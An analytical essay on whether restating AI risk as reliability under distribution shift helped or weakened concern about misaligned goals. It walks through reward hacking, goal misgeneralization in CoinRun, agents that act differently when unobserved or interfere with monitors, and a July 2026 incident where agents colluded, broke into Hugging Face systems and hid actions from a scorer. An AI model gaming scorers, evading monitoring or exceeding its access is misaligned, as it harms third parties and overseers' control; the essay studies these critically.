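# Did Recasting AI Risk as a Reliability Problem Spread or Weaken Concern About Misaligned Goals?

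## How AI risk was restated as a reliability problem in 2015 and 2016

AI safety is the field of research that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. The best-known early writing in the field dealt mainly with the danger that a machine more capable than any human would pursue the wrong goal. In 2015 and 2016, several researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI that builds programs that learn from data, began to describe the danger differently. They asked whether a learned system would keep behaving well in conditions its training did not cover, the kind of question engineers already ask about bridges and autopilots. Supporters of the new wording credit it with bringing machine learning researchers into AI safety, while critics argue that it drew attention away from the original worry.

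An objective is the formal measure that designers give a learning system to maximise, such as the share of words that a speech recogniser gets right. Misaligned goals are aims that a system pursues competently but that its designers did not intend. Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. The reliability framing presents AI safety as the problem of keeping a system's behaviour good under distribution shift, rare events and unforeseen conditions. A system that fails under distribution shift may simply be incompetent in its new surroundings, whereas a system with misaligned goals does more harm the more competent it is.

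### The older worry

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, developed the argument about misaligned goals from the early 2000s on. Bostrom gave it its fullest form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A very intelligent machine therefore need not have decent values. Its makers would have to supply them, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine with nearly any goal has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both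 help it achieve the goal. Such a machine would resist correction, and if it were capable enough it would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument doesn't require a malfunction, because the machine would be doing what its objective calls for.

Many machine learning researchers dismissed this concern. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, the text of a podcast for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, recalled that researchers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on focusing only on short-term issues, but then described work on control, transparency and bias. The complaint was partly about method. Dario Amodei, a guest on the podcast, said that critics such as the computer scientist Oren Etzioni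 found the long-term worry vague and questioned how anyone would work on it. Few people were working on it at the time. GiveWell (2015), in *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each.

Some of those who restated the problem knew the older argument well and had quarrelled with its proponents over tactics. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, met Yudkowsky together with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Karnofsky began by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told one another how bad they thought MIRI's strategy was.

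### Three texts of 2015

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI in January 2015. A paper that drew on the attendees' comments became the basis of an open letter, which collected more than 8,000 signatures. In its later journal form, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, it divides the work into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term half includes economics, law and ethics. Its computer science, though, falls under four headings that return in the long-term half:

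- Verification asks for proof that a system has certain formal properties. In the long term the system may rewrite itself many times over, and then the usual proof methods run into Gödel's incompleteness theorem.
- Validity asks whether a system that meets its formal requirements still has unwanted effects. In the long term this becomes the problem of "aligning" the values of powerful systems with human ones.
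- Security means keeping attackers out of the system, and later on also means building containers for systems that might misbehave.
- Control means that people can still intervene once the system is running. For the long term Russell and colleagues wanted "corrigible" systems, which do not try to avoid shutdown or repurposing.

Russell and colleagues put nearly all of the older concern about misaligned goals in the long-term half of their paper, under validity and control, along with Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. They defended including this concern by comparing the research to home insurance, arguing that a non-negligible chance of human-level AI is enough to justify a modest investment.

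In their discussion of validity, Russell and colleagues treat reliability failures and wrong objectives together. A proof about a system can show that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The proof can be sound and the system still bad, either because φ is false of the real world, which is a reliability failure closely related to distribution shift, or because ψ was the wrong thing to require. Their example of a wrong objective is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and cleans it up again. They count both kinds of failure as failures of robustness because they use "robust" to mean that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is much broader than the usual technical sense. A reader who knew only the technical sense could sign the letter without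 noticing that it covered misaligned goals.

Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning, wrote *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) for his colleagues. He asked whether AI deserves as much engineering care as a bridge, and whether it deserves precautions beyond that. He treated the first question as one of ordinary engineering, and thought that machine learning fell short of even a typical standard. Learned models are opaque and cannot be separated into modules. They are also fragile, and nobody can say in advance when they will work in a new situation. He cited an experiment by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu in which a program that identifies names in text was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked much the same. This is a clear example of distribution shift, and Steinhardt expected little dispute about it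 among machine learning researchers.

Steinhardt used "extraordinary engineering" to mean precautions against catastrophe on a global scale. He named five possible sources of such a catastrophe: cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, opaque systems in important roles, and "mis-optimization", where a highly capable AI acquires power and pursues too narrow a goal. The last restates the older concern about misaligned goals. Steinhardt rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis but reached a similar conclusion by reasoning from machine learning. A system that learns false facts will make wrong predictions and can notice them, but one that learns the wrong values may never get feedback that corrects them. Capabilities are therefore easier to improve than values, and he thought this asymmetry was fundamental rather than a temporary feature of current methods.

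He then proposed five directions for present-day research with the distant future in mind. One was algorithms that learn values instead of having a programmer specify them. Another was learning from weak and indirect evidence, which value learning would need because people often misjudge what they value and act against it. The others were formal specification, transparency, and the study of particular risks in advance. The five do not include robustness to distribution shift, which he had already covered under ordinary engineering. The order of the essay suggests that he started with problems his colleagues already acknowledged to make them more willing to consider one they did not.

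People still disagree about whether ordinary engineering would be enough to make AI safe. The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote in 2021 that with the safety practices of other engineering fields "we'll get there". Achiam counted himself among those worried about existential risk, but conceded that most of them would reject his view.

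The third text, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), was an opinion article in Communications of the ACM by two senior AI researchers, Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. They remarked that the alarm about human survival came mostly from outside computer science. They also doubted that an AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by designing ever better versions of itself, because this ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. Nobody had studied the possibility formally, though, and they allowed that self-design might still bring large jumps in competence. They wanted research on loss of control to continue even if computer scientists thought the danger tiny and remote. They gave more weight to five nearer risks and asked for intensive work on them: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared control between people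 and machines, and effects on jobs and wealth.

Dietterich and Horvitz discussed reliability under bugs, asking for good behaviour in unforeseen situations and suggesting a monitoring layer that checks a system's actions against its designer's intentions. They discussed wrong instructions under the name "Sorcerer's Apprentice", with the example of a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and might drive at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many stories of runaway superintelligence are variations on this theme, and their remedy is a system that works out what people mean and asks when it is unsure. The article therefore treats misaligned goals as a near-term problem with a sensible engineering answer. It leaves out the step in Omohundro's argument that made the older concern frightening, which is that a system would have its own reason to resist correction.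 The car in their example has no such reason to resist a passenger who tells it to slow down.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Amodei, Olah and colleagues published the most technical of the restatements, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in June 2016. The six researchers, who included Steinhardt, came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They sorted five problems by the point at which things go wrong, and illustrated each with an imaginary cleaning robot.

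| Cause | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The designer specifies the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The designer specifies the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its vision so that it finds no messes |
| The right objective is too expensive to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's belongings, since it cannot ask about each item |
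| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Use factory-floor methods in an office |

Three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems* concern the objective, and the other two, safe exploration and distributional shift, concern the learning process, so the paper is only partly about reliability. Reward hacking is a small-scale case of misaligned goals, because the robot gets high reward without doing what its designer wanted. Amodei and colleagues noted that an agent which has found an easy way to high reward "won't be inclined to stop". They also argued that bad objectives have general causes, in answer to the objection that these are just individual designers' mistakes and not a topic for research. For instance, a robot can judge the state of an office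 only through imperfect sensors, and a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimizes hard for that measure.

Safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature to review. Side effects and reward hacking had much less, and the six authors called their own suggestions preliminary. A machine learning researcher starting work in 2016 would have found familiar methods for the first two problems, which concern reliability, but rather few for the other two.

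Amodei et al. (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, said little about superintelligence. They wrote that public discussion had dwelt on extreme scenarios, but that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to imprecise speculation. They did not call the scenarios impossible, and they expected their five problems to matter more as AI became more capable. In Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) more bluntly described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative". He wanted practical ways to build systems that "operate safely and reliably".

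Amodei gave his reasons to Seth Baum, who directed the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in the podcast that Conn introduced that August. His interest began with the brittleness of speech recognisers, which did very well on clean recordings of unaccented American speakers but terribly on accents and noise. He also cited a Google photo program that had labelled black people as gorillas, and his own later move into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting on its surroundings and can do physical damage. When he looked for earlier work, he found it scattered across literatures that had little to do with one another. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he believed that researchers should for now keep to the kinds of system that exist. The paper was meant to fill the gap between the scattered earlier work and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's writing.

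Amodei thought he was still addressing the same subject. If the five problems arise in a system more powerful than humans, he said, "that's how you get to some of the scenarios that Bostrom is describing". He singled out side effects and reward hacking as the closest match. His disagreement with the people worried about long-term risk was "more tactical", in that he wanted problems he could test, so that each experiment would correct the next. These remarks are good evidence of what he intended but not of whether the plan would work, and he described the connection to long-term risk as a hope.

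Amodei was pleased with the paper's reception. Etzioni told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Amodei said that since joining OpenAI he had heard from a number of people, some new to machine learning and some established in it, who wanted to work on these topics. But people who approach an author are a poor sample of a field, and Etzioni could praise the questions without sharing the older worry about misaligned goals. There was already some confusion about whether the questions were long-term. In June Olah had called all five "long-term research questions" and minor issues for the present, but ten weeks later Amodei agreed that the paper focused on shorter-term issues.

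MIRI also used the new vocabulary. The Future of Life Institute published *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk about MIRI's 2016 research agenda. The talk covers how to ensure that future systems resembling today's "robustly act as intended".

### Two claims about the effect

One view is that the reliability framing brought machine learning researchers to the problem of misaligned goals. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, later described this in the Alignment Newsletter as a deliberate strategy. With his colleagues, he would try "winning them over with interesting problems" and making safety research a source of prestige, rather than arguing about alignment philosophy. He added that the community could not grow if it ignored near-term concerns or sneered at people who worked on them.

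The dilution claim is that the reliability framing replaced or obscured the concern about misaligned goals. On this view, researchers were drawn to the interesting problems and kept working on those. A further charge is safety-washing, which means presenting work or products as safer, or as safety research, when they do little specifically for safety.

Stated this loosely, either claim can absorb almost any fact. They become testable once each has to predict something that the other does not.

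| Evidence | If the bridge claim is right | If the dilution claim is right |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Reliability papers lead on to papers about misaligned goals, through citations, shared authors or borrowed methods | Reliability papers multiply by themselves, and work on goals becomes a smaller share of what researchers call safety |
| People | Researchers who begin with robustness later take up misaligned goals, or at least come to take them seriously | They stay with robustness, and their opinion of long-term concerns does not change |
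| Agendas | Funders, laboratories and governments that adopt the language of reliability go on to name misaligned goals and pay for work on them | They adopt the language and go no further |
| Benchmarks | Better scores on reliability tests reflect safety work that general progress in AI would not have delivered anyway | Scores rise with models' general ability, so that ordinary engineering passes for safety work |

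Concern about misaligned goals could have both spread and weakened, since the number of people working on the problem can grow while their share of the field shrinks. Much of the disagreement depends on which of these a writer counts. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a later agenda whose co-authors include Steinhardt and John Schulman from the *Concrete Problems* group, made "Alignment" one of its four headings, alongside "Robustness". Some readers will take this as evidence that misaligned goals had become a standard topic in machine learning, and others as evidence that they had been reduced to one topic among four.

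Some people would not regard a smaller share of attention for misaligned goals as a loss. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad concept that covers all efforts to prevent harm from AI systems, including bias and misinformation, and argues that people should judge each effort on its merits. This argument is about what the field should value, and it leaves open whether the reliability framing drew attention away from misaligned goals.

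Growth in the field after 2016 would not settle much either. The field started so small that almost any growth looks impressive, and rapid progress in AI gave researchers a reason to worry regardless of how the risk was described. To support the bridge claim, the evidence has to show that people or ideas moved from reliability to misaligned goals.

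## What a reliability formulation captures of misaligned goals and what it misses

How easily a researcher could move from reliability to misaligned goals depends on how much of the problem of misaligned goals is also a reliability problem. If misaligned goals are one kind of failure under distribution shift, anyone who works on distribution shift is already working on part of the older concern, but otherwise they could solve distribution shift completely without reducing that concern. Machine learning researchers define distribution shift precisely enough to answer much of this question by analysis alone, and experiments since 2021 provide evidence on some of the rest.

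### Two gaps between training and use

Designers train a system on many situations, using a loss L to score what it does in each. A higher loss means a worse result. The training distribution p gives the probability of each situation x during training, and the deployment distribution q gives its probability in use. The expected losses L(p) and L(q) are the averages of L over situations drawn from p and q, respectively. Under distribution shift, p and q differ, and L(q) is usually higher than L(p).

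In the simplest case, covariate shift, the mix of situations changes but the right response to each one stays the same. A speech recogniser may encounter more background noise in use than in training, but the correct transcription of a sentence does not change. Engineers can then estimate L(q) from their training data by multiplying the loss on each training situation by an importance weight, q(x)/p(x), and taking the average. If noisy recordings make up 5% of the training data and 40% of what users say, each noisy recording gets a weight of 8. The method works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. It cannot correct for situations that never came up in training, because they have no recorded loss to multiply.

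None of this refers to what people want from the system. Let L∗ be the loss that reflects what they want, with all the harm included. Designers watch L(p) during training, but what matters in use is L∗(q). The difference splits into two parts:

L∗(q) − L(p) = [L∗(q) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L(p)]

The first bracket, the objective gap, compares the right loss with the designers' loss over the situations that arise in use. The second, the shift gap, compares the designers' loss in use with the same loss in training. The split is a convenience for this comparison, not an established result, and it holds because L(q) cancels.

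Reliability research works on the shift gap. More varied training data and importance weighting help to close it, and out-of-distribution detection, by which a system recognises inputs unlike its training data, limits the damage where it remains. Even if these methods brought L(q) down to L(p), the full objective gap would remain. For example, the cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* that disables its own vision so that it finds no messes could do so with perfect reliability in every building it enters.

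Some of the disagreement about whether misalignment "is" distribution shift comes from how the harm is divided. Suppose the designers' loss L agrees with L∗ in every training situation and differs from it only in use. The split above attributes the resulting harm to the objective gap. But one could equally compare L∗ with L under p, find no difference, and then move from p to q under L∗, which would attribute all the harm to shift. Both calculations are correct, so people who agree on every fact about a failure can still classify it differently.

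### Equal reliability and unequal harm

Two agents could each fail in 100 of 1,000 episodes under distribution shift, one by stalling and the other by competently pursuing a wrong goal.

| | Stalling agent | Wrong-goal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 episodes | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability | 90% | 90% |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 50 |
| Total harm | 100 | 5,000 |

If L simply counts failures, L(q) is 0.1 for both agents. If neither failed in training, the shift gap is also 0.1 for both, and a reliability test scores them equally. L∗, which counts harm, averages 0.1 per episode for the stalling agent and 5 for the wrong-goal agent, so the objective gap is 0 for the first and 4.9 for the second. To reduce the wrong-goal agent's harm to the stalling agent's level through reliability alone, engineers would have to cut its failures from 100 to 2, a reliability of 99.8%.

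A competent safety engineer would weight failures by severity, and the formalism can represent misaligned goals this way. With harm written into L, the wrong-goal agent's shift gap would be 5. But the engineer has to know the figure of 50 beforehand. The harm from stalling can't exceed what the task was worth, whereas the harm from pursuing a wrong goal grows with the agent's competence. A later version might therefore fail half as often but do ten times the damage per failure. An accuracy score under shifted conditions would reflect the lower failure rate but not the greater damage.

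### CoinRun

Agents that pursue the wrong goal have appeared in real experiments. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways an agent can fail in new surroundings. It may fail to do anything sensible, which is a capability generalization failure, or it may keep its skills but pursue an unintended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. They argued that the second kind of agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incapable one poses only the risk of accidents.

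Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of points. They trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them on levels where it lay at a random spot within reach. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

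The designers specified the reward correctly, since they wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. If missed reward counts as loss, L and L∗ are the same, so the objective gap is zero and the whole failure lies in the shift gap. On this accounting, goal misgeneralization is a reliability problem. Yet testing on another million levels drawn from p would not reveal it, because an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the right earn the same reward on every training level. Importance weights do not help either, because a level with its coin in the middle has p(x) = 0.

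The problem was easy to fix once the experimenters knew what was wrong. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents pursued the coin far more often, and more randomisation helped further. At 2%, a level with its coin away from the wall had a weight of 50, whereas before its weight was undefined. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the paper from which Langosco and colleagues took the term, replicated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and those agents went on to find coins anywhere. More randomisation was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the upper right corner, then placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger region around the corner. The mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

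In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested on a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Its training had not established whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape. More data of the same kind would not have resolved the ambiguity, and the designers would have had to notice it themselves.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained with a method called ACE learned to go for the coin without receiving any reward information in the changed levels. But the agent kept learning in those levels, so it had situations from q to learn from. In nearly all their experiments, Langosco and colleagues did not give their agents such situations to learn from, and designers who fear an unforeseen situation do not have them either.

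Such an agent's goal is harder to identify than the game suggests. Langosco and colleagues trained an actor to choose moves and a critic to estimate how good each position was. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was in view. To test whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, the experimenters made the wall passable. The actor went straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, and neither had learned to target the coin.

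Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test of whether a failing system is pursuing a goal at all. It compares the probability that the system's path through an environment came from an agent seeking some reward with the probability that it came from a "device" following a fixed rule. If the test reward is low and the agent explanation is more probable, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a toy grid, they calculated that the agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got lost. This measurement would separate the stalling agent from the wrong-goal agent. But Langosco and colleagues warned that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so it is not available for the systems people worry about.

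The experiment drew on both traditions, taking its games from a suite built for research on generalization and its hypothesis from writers on misaligned goals. Langosco and colleagues traced public discussion of the hypothesis back to 2016, when Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano discussed it. The suite's makers had designed it to produce robust behaviour, but agents trained on it failed when researchers testing the hypothesis moved the coin.

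### When the system influences its own conditions

In CoinRun, the experimenters chose q, and the agent could not influence it. Reliability engineering normally assumes something similar, for example that the wind a bridge must withstand does not depend on which bolts the inspectors checked.

A system that behaves differently when nobody is watching breaks this assumption. We can define each situation x to include whether the system has reason to believe people are observing it. Every training episode is then observed, and so is every test the system can recognise. Unobserved situations therefore have p(x) = 0, as the displaced coins did. The designers can't fix this by making 2% of training episodes unobserved, as they could with the coins, because any episode whose result they record is observed. They can only try to keep the system from detecting the observation.

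The deployment distribution q is also no longer fixed, because a capable system may affect how often it goes unobserved, for instance by waiting for a lapse in monitoring or by interfering with the monitor. q then depends on the system, so training that changes the system also changes q. An estimate of L(q) for one model may not hold for its successor, even if the outside world stays the same. Security researchers are used to opponents who adapt to defences, but they usually assume that the opponent is separate from the system they are protecting.

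### Plaut's case for treating misalignment as misgeneralization

Benjamin Plaut, a computer scientist who has published on safe learning with Stuart Russell, argues in a recent research agenda that the reliability framing can still cover misaligned goals. If a system had done bad things in training, its makers would presumably not have released it, so when it does bad things in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. This reasoning is easy to accept for medical errors and car crashes, and Plaut extends it to rogue AI.

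Under the usual definition, an agent is aligned if its true goal matches the goal its designer intended. Plaut objects that nobody can observe a true goal directly, and that the notion may not be coherent. A paperclip maximiser with no opportunity to break the law behaves like a law-abiding one, and a deceptive agent behaves well while people supervise it. He argues that people ultimately care about behaviour, and that a wrong goal matters because it predicts bad behaviour later. He would therefore ask whether an agent's good behaviour generalises to other situations. On this view, the change from supervised to unsupervised is a distribution shift, and it is the one that causes the deceptive agent to misbehave.

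He claims that one advantage of this view is that experimenters can test it directly. They can do this with displaced coins, but the advantage is much smaller for the shift from supervised to unsupervised behaviour, because testing unsupervised behaviour is itself a kind of supervision. His reformulation includes misaligned goals in the reliability framing, but in the part where measurement is hardest.

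Plaut's practical proposals follow from his belief that distribution shift is inevitable. Designers cannot cover every situation in training, partly because the world keeps changing. They also cannot count on a system to generalize correctly, since the training data may not contain the answer. A coffee-making robot that has only ever worked on clear surfaces cannot infer from its training whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. Constant human supervision would be too slow and need too many people. Plaut therefore proposes an agent that recognises unfamiliar situations and then acts cautiously, by asking for help or falling back on something safe such as doing nothing.

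Plaut and his collaborators tried this on the CoinRun and maze tasks. Sophisticated out-of-distribution detection methods were ineffective at spotting episodes in which the agent pursued the wrong goal. A crude rule worked better, which was to have the agent ask for help after working on a level for a while without solving it. This makes sense because a level with its coin in the middle looks almost exactly like one with its coin at the end. Moving the coin changes what the image means for the task, and Plaut calls detecting such changes a major open problem. His rule depends on knowing that the level is still unsolved, which is clear in a game but not in many real tasks.

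Other parts of the agenda have gone better. Plaut and his co-authors proved that an algorithm that consults a mentor can approach the mentor's performance over time while asking questions at a rate that falls to zero, even when some errors are irreversible. In an experiment with language-model agents, the researchers used the prompt to tell each agent that it could quit and should do so if it could not rule out negative consequences. Average safety rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

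Plaut also says that the framework does not cover failures that already occurred in training, whether people saw them and did not fix them or missed them because they were rare. It also leaves out harm from the interaction of several agents that would each be safe alone, and most of the technical problems of privacy. He keeps the goal-based view as a complement to his own because he grants that an agent that aims at safety and falls short differs in an important way from one that never aims at it. The stalling agent and the wrong-goal agent differ in much the same way. This difference also matters for his remedy, since he accepts that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He argues that caution belongs in the training process, where it can produce an agent that is unsure of its objective and so has a reason to ask. He does not offer it as a way to catch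 a misaligned agent after release.

### Yudkowsky's use of the same language

The vocabulary of distribution shift can describe misaligned goals, and Yudkowsky uses it that way. His 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which gives 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, describes the central technical difficulty as instilling good behaviour under safe conditions and having it carry over a large distributional shift to dangerous ones. He argues that operating at a much higher level of intelligence is a drastic shift, and that some problems appear only after it. He also claims that capabilities generalize further than alignment does, which is the pattern in CoinRun, where the agent's skill at dodging carried over but its interest in the coin did not.

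Yudkowsky disagrees with reliability engineers about what anyone can do about the shift. Engineers normally put a system into service, see what breaks and repair it. Yudkowsky holds that there will be a first critical try at a dangerous level of ability, and that designers must get alignment right on that try. In the notation above, no one can draw a sample from q in advance and survive a bad one. He also denies that training on the right loss reliably produces a system that pursues it, so he expects trouble even with an objective gap of zero. Plaut and Yudkowsky can thus both describe misalignment as a failure to generalize and still disagree about whether we can learn much from experiments on present systems, a dispute with its own literature.

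### Incoherent errors and consistent ones

The worry about wrong goals assumes that a system that fails will fail in a consistent direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by asking whether capable models fail by steadily pursuing something unintended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

They put the same question to the same model repeatedly, as a rule at least 30 times, and divided its error into two parts:

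error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0 the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1 its mistakes have no consistent direction. Because the measure is a ratio, a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence.

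Hägele and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, using science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Difficulty explains some of this, since hard questions take longer. But when the researchers split the attempts at a single question into longer and shorter ones, the longer attempts were still clearly more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

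As the Qwen3 models grew, to a maximum of 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the target sooner than how to keep moving toward it. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers and didn't change bias, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

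From this they predict that advanced AI will cause something like industrial accidents more often than it will steadily pursue a misaligned goal. This supports the reliability framing more directly than anything in Plaut's agenda. But they qualify the prediction, because part of the bias can come from the objective gap, the difference between the training objective and the intended one, and they believe their own tasks had no meaningful gap. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that this part of the bias will come to dominate as models improve, because the other errors shrink and it does not. They conclude that research on reward hacking and misspecified goals becomes relatively more important.

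Error-incoherence measures whether a failure repeats, not whether the failing run was purposeful, so it can give the two imaginary agents the same score. Suppose that each agent succeeds at any given task nine times in ten, that its failures fall at random, and that a success scores 1 and a failure 0. With the squared error that Hägele and colleagues used for programming tasks, the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and error-incoherence is 90%, both for the agent that stalls and for the agent that competently pursues a wrong goal. If the failures fall on the same 100 tasks every time, error-incoherence is zero for both. A model that skillfully pursued a harmful goal in one run out of ten would therefore be classed as a hot mess.

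Giving a wrong answer to a chemistry question also doesn't amount to pursuing a goal. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers because bias can't be defined without one, which excluded most of the open-ended situations in which a model could reveal a goal. On open-ended safety questions, they could measure only how much the answers varied. Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time to a question about being disconnected, but a model with a fixed aim could also vary its wording. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and agents now run for far longer than the study's tasks required.

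### A hard case from July 2026

An incident in July 2026 tests all of these accounts. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. During the tests, agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, another nonprofit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents joined the unsanctioned exchange and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

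METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had assumed they wanted to steal the answers, as she wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). But within hours the agents had a general way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. They believed, wrongly, that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Greenblatt (2026), a co-author of METR's report, wrote in a summary that learning about the scorer was the most common reason in the agents' written reasoning, and that others were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for shared resources. In its technical report, OpenAI put more weight on the search for solutions. In both accounts, the agents worked very skilfully towards passing the test, by means their designers did not intend. The agents'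 reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assignment.

OpenAI describes the episode partly in terms of reliability, as an outlier that arose from a rare combination of conditions. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were apparently impossible, since no model had ever solved them, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from these 198. The agents could also keep working for a very long time, and messages from other agents took them outside the distribution of situations they were trained on. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the ordinary ChatGPT setup and instructions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. Behaviour that depends so heavily on conditions looks like a failure under distribution shift. But it would look the same if the agents' aims had not changed and the new conditions had removed the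 opportunity to act on them, as with Plaut's paperclip maximiser that has no chance to break the law.

The training records suggest that the objective was at fault. OpenAI found that similar cheating had earned reward in training. In one case, an agent broke into the place where a reference program was stored, copied it, and received full credit. Probing of the surrounding infrastructure became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. The loss the designers trained on was therefore low while the loss they cared about was high, even under p. Plaut presumes at the outset that a system which misbehaved in training would not have gone further. That presumption did not hold here, so on his own terms this part of the failure lies outside his framework.

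A reliability figure based on the test score would not have reflected the attack at all. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer did not check how agents had obtained their answers, so the attack did not improve their score. L was the same with or without the attack, and all the harm to Hugging Face falls in the objective gap.

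The prediction of Hägele and colleagues also fits this case poorly. METR counted 533 agents that had been in the exchange for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the exchange, whereas on the hot-mess account their behaviour should have been more scattered. These were not independent trials, since the agents persuaded and instructed one another, and OpenAI also found them getting in each other's way. Still, hundreds of agents worked for days on a common project that no human had set them. A single incident cannot show how common such failures are, but this one shows that long runs do not always become incoherent.

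The incident supports some parts of the older worry but not others. Cotra was struck by agents that gave up their own chance of success to help the group, and she judged the incident more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. A commenter on her essay proposed a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. This fits Bostrom's argument, in which the danger comes from just such a system. Omohundro's claim about resources also found some support, because OpenAI describes agents that collected access and information for their general usefulness to the group. But there was no sign of a lasting aim directed against people. The agents' attempts to disguise their actions were aimed almost entirely at the automatic scorer. A month before the incident, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) had found that agents facing hard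 tasks routinely deceived or overreached to finish them, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious action to gain long-term power.

So the agents did competently pursue an unintended aim, as the definition of misaligned goals requires. It is still unclear how much of this came from faulty rewards and how much from unfamiliar conditions, and therefore whether better objectives or better generalization would have prevented it. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and METR's investigators could not run the main model themselves. Readers complained about these limits under the LessWrong post of the same title (2026). The only published evidence on the training runs comes from OpenAI.

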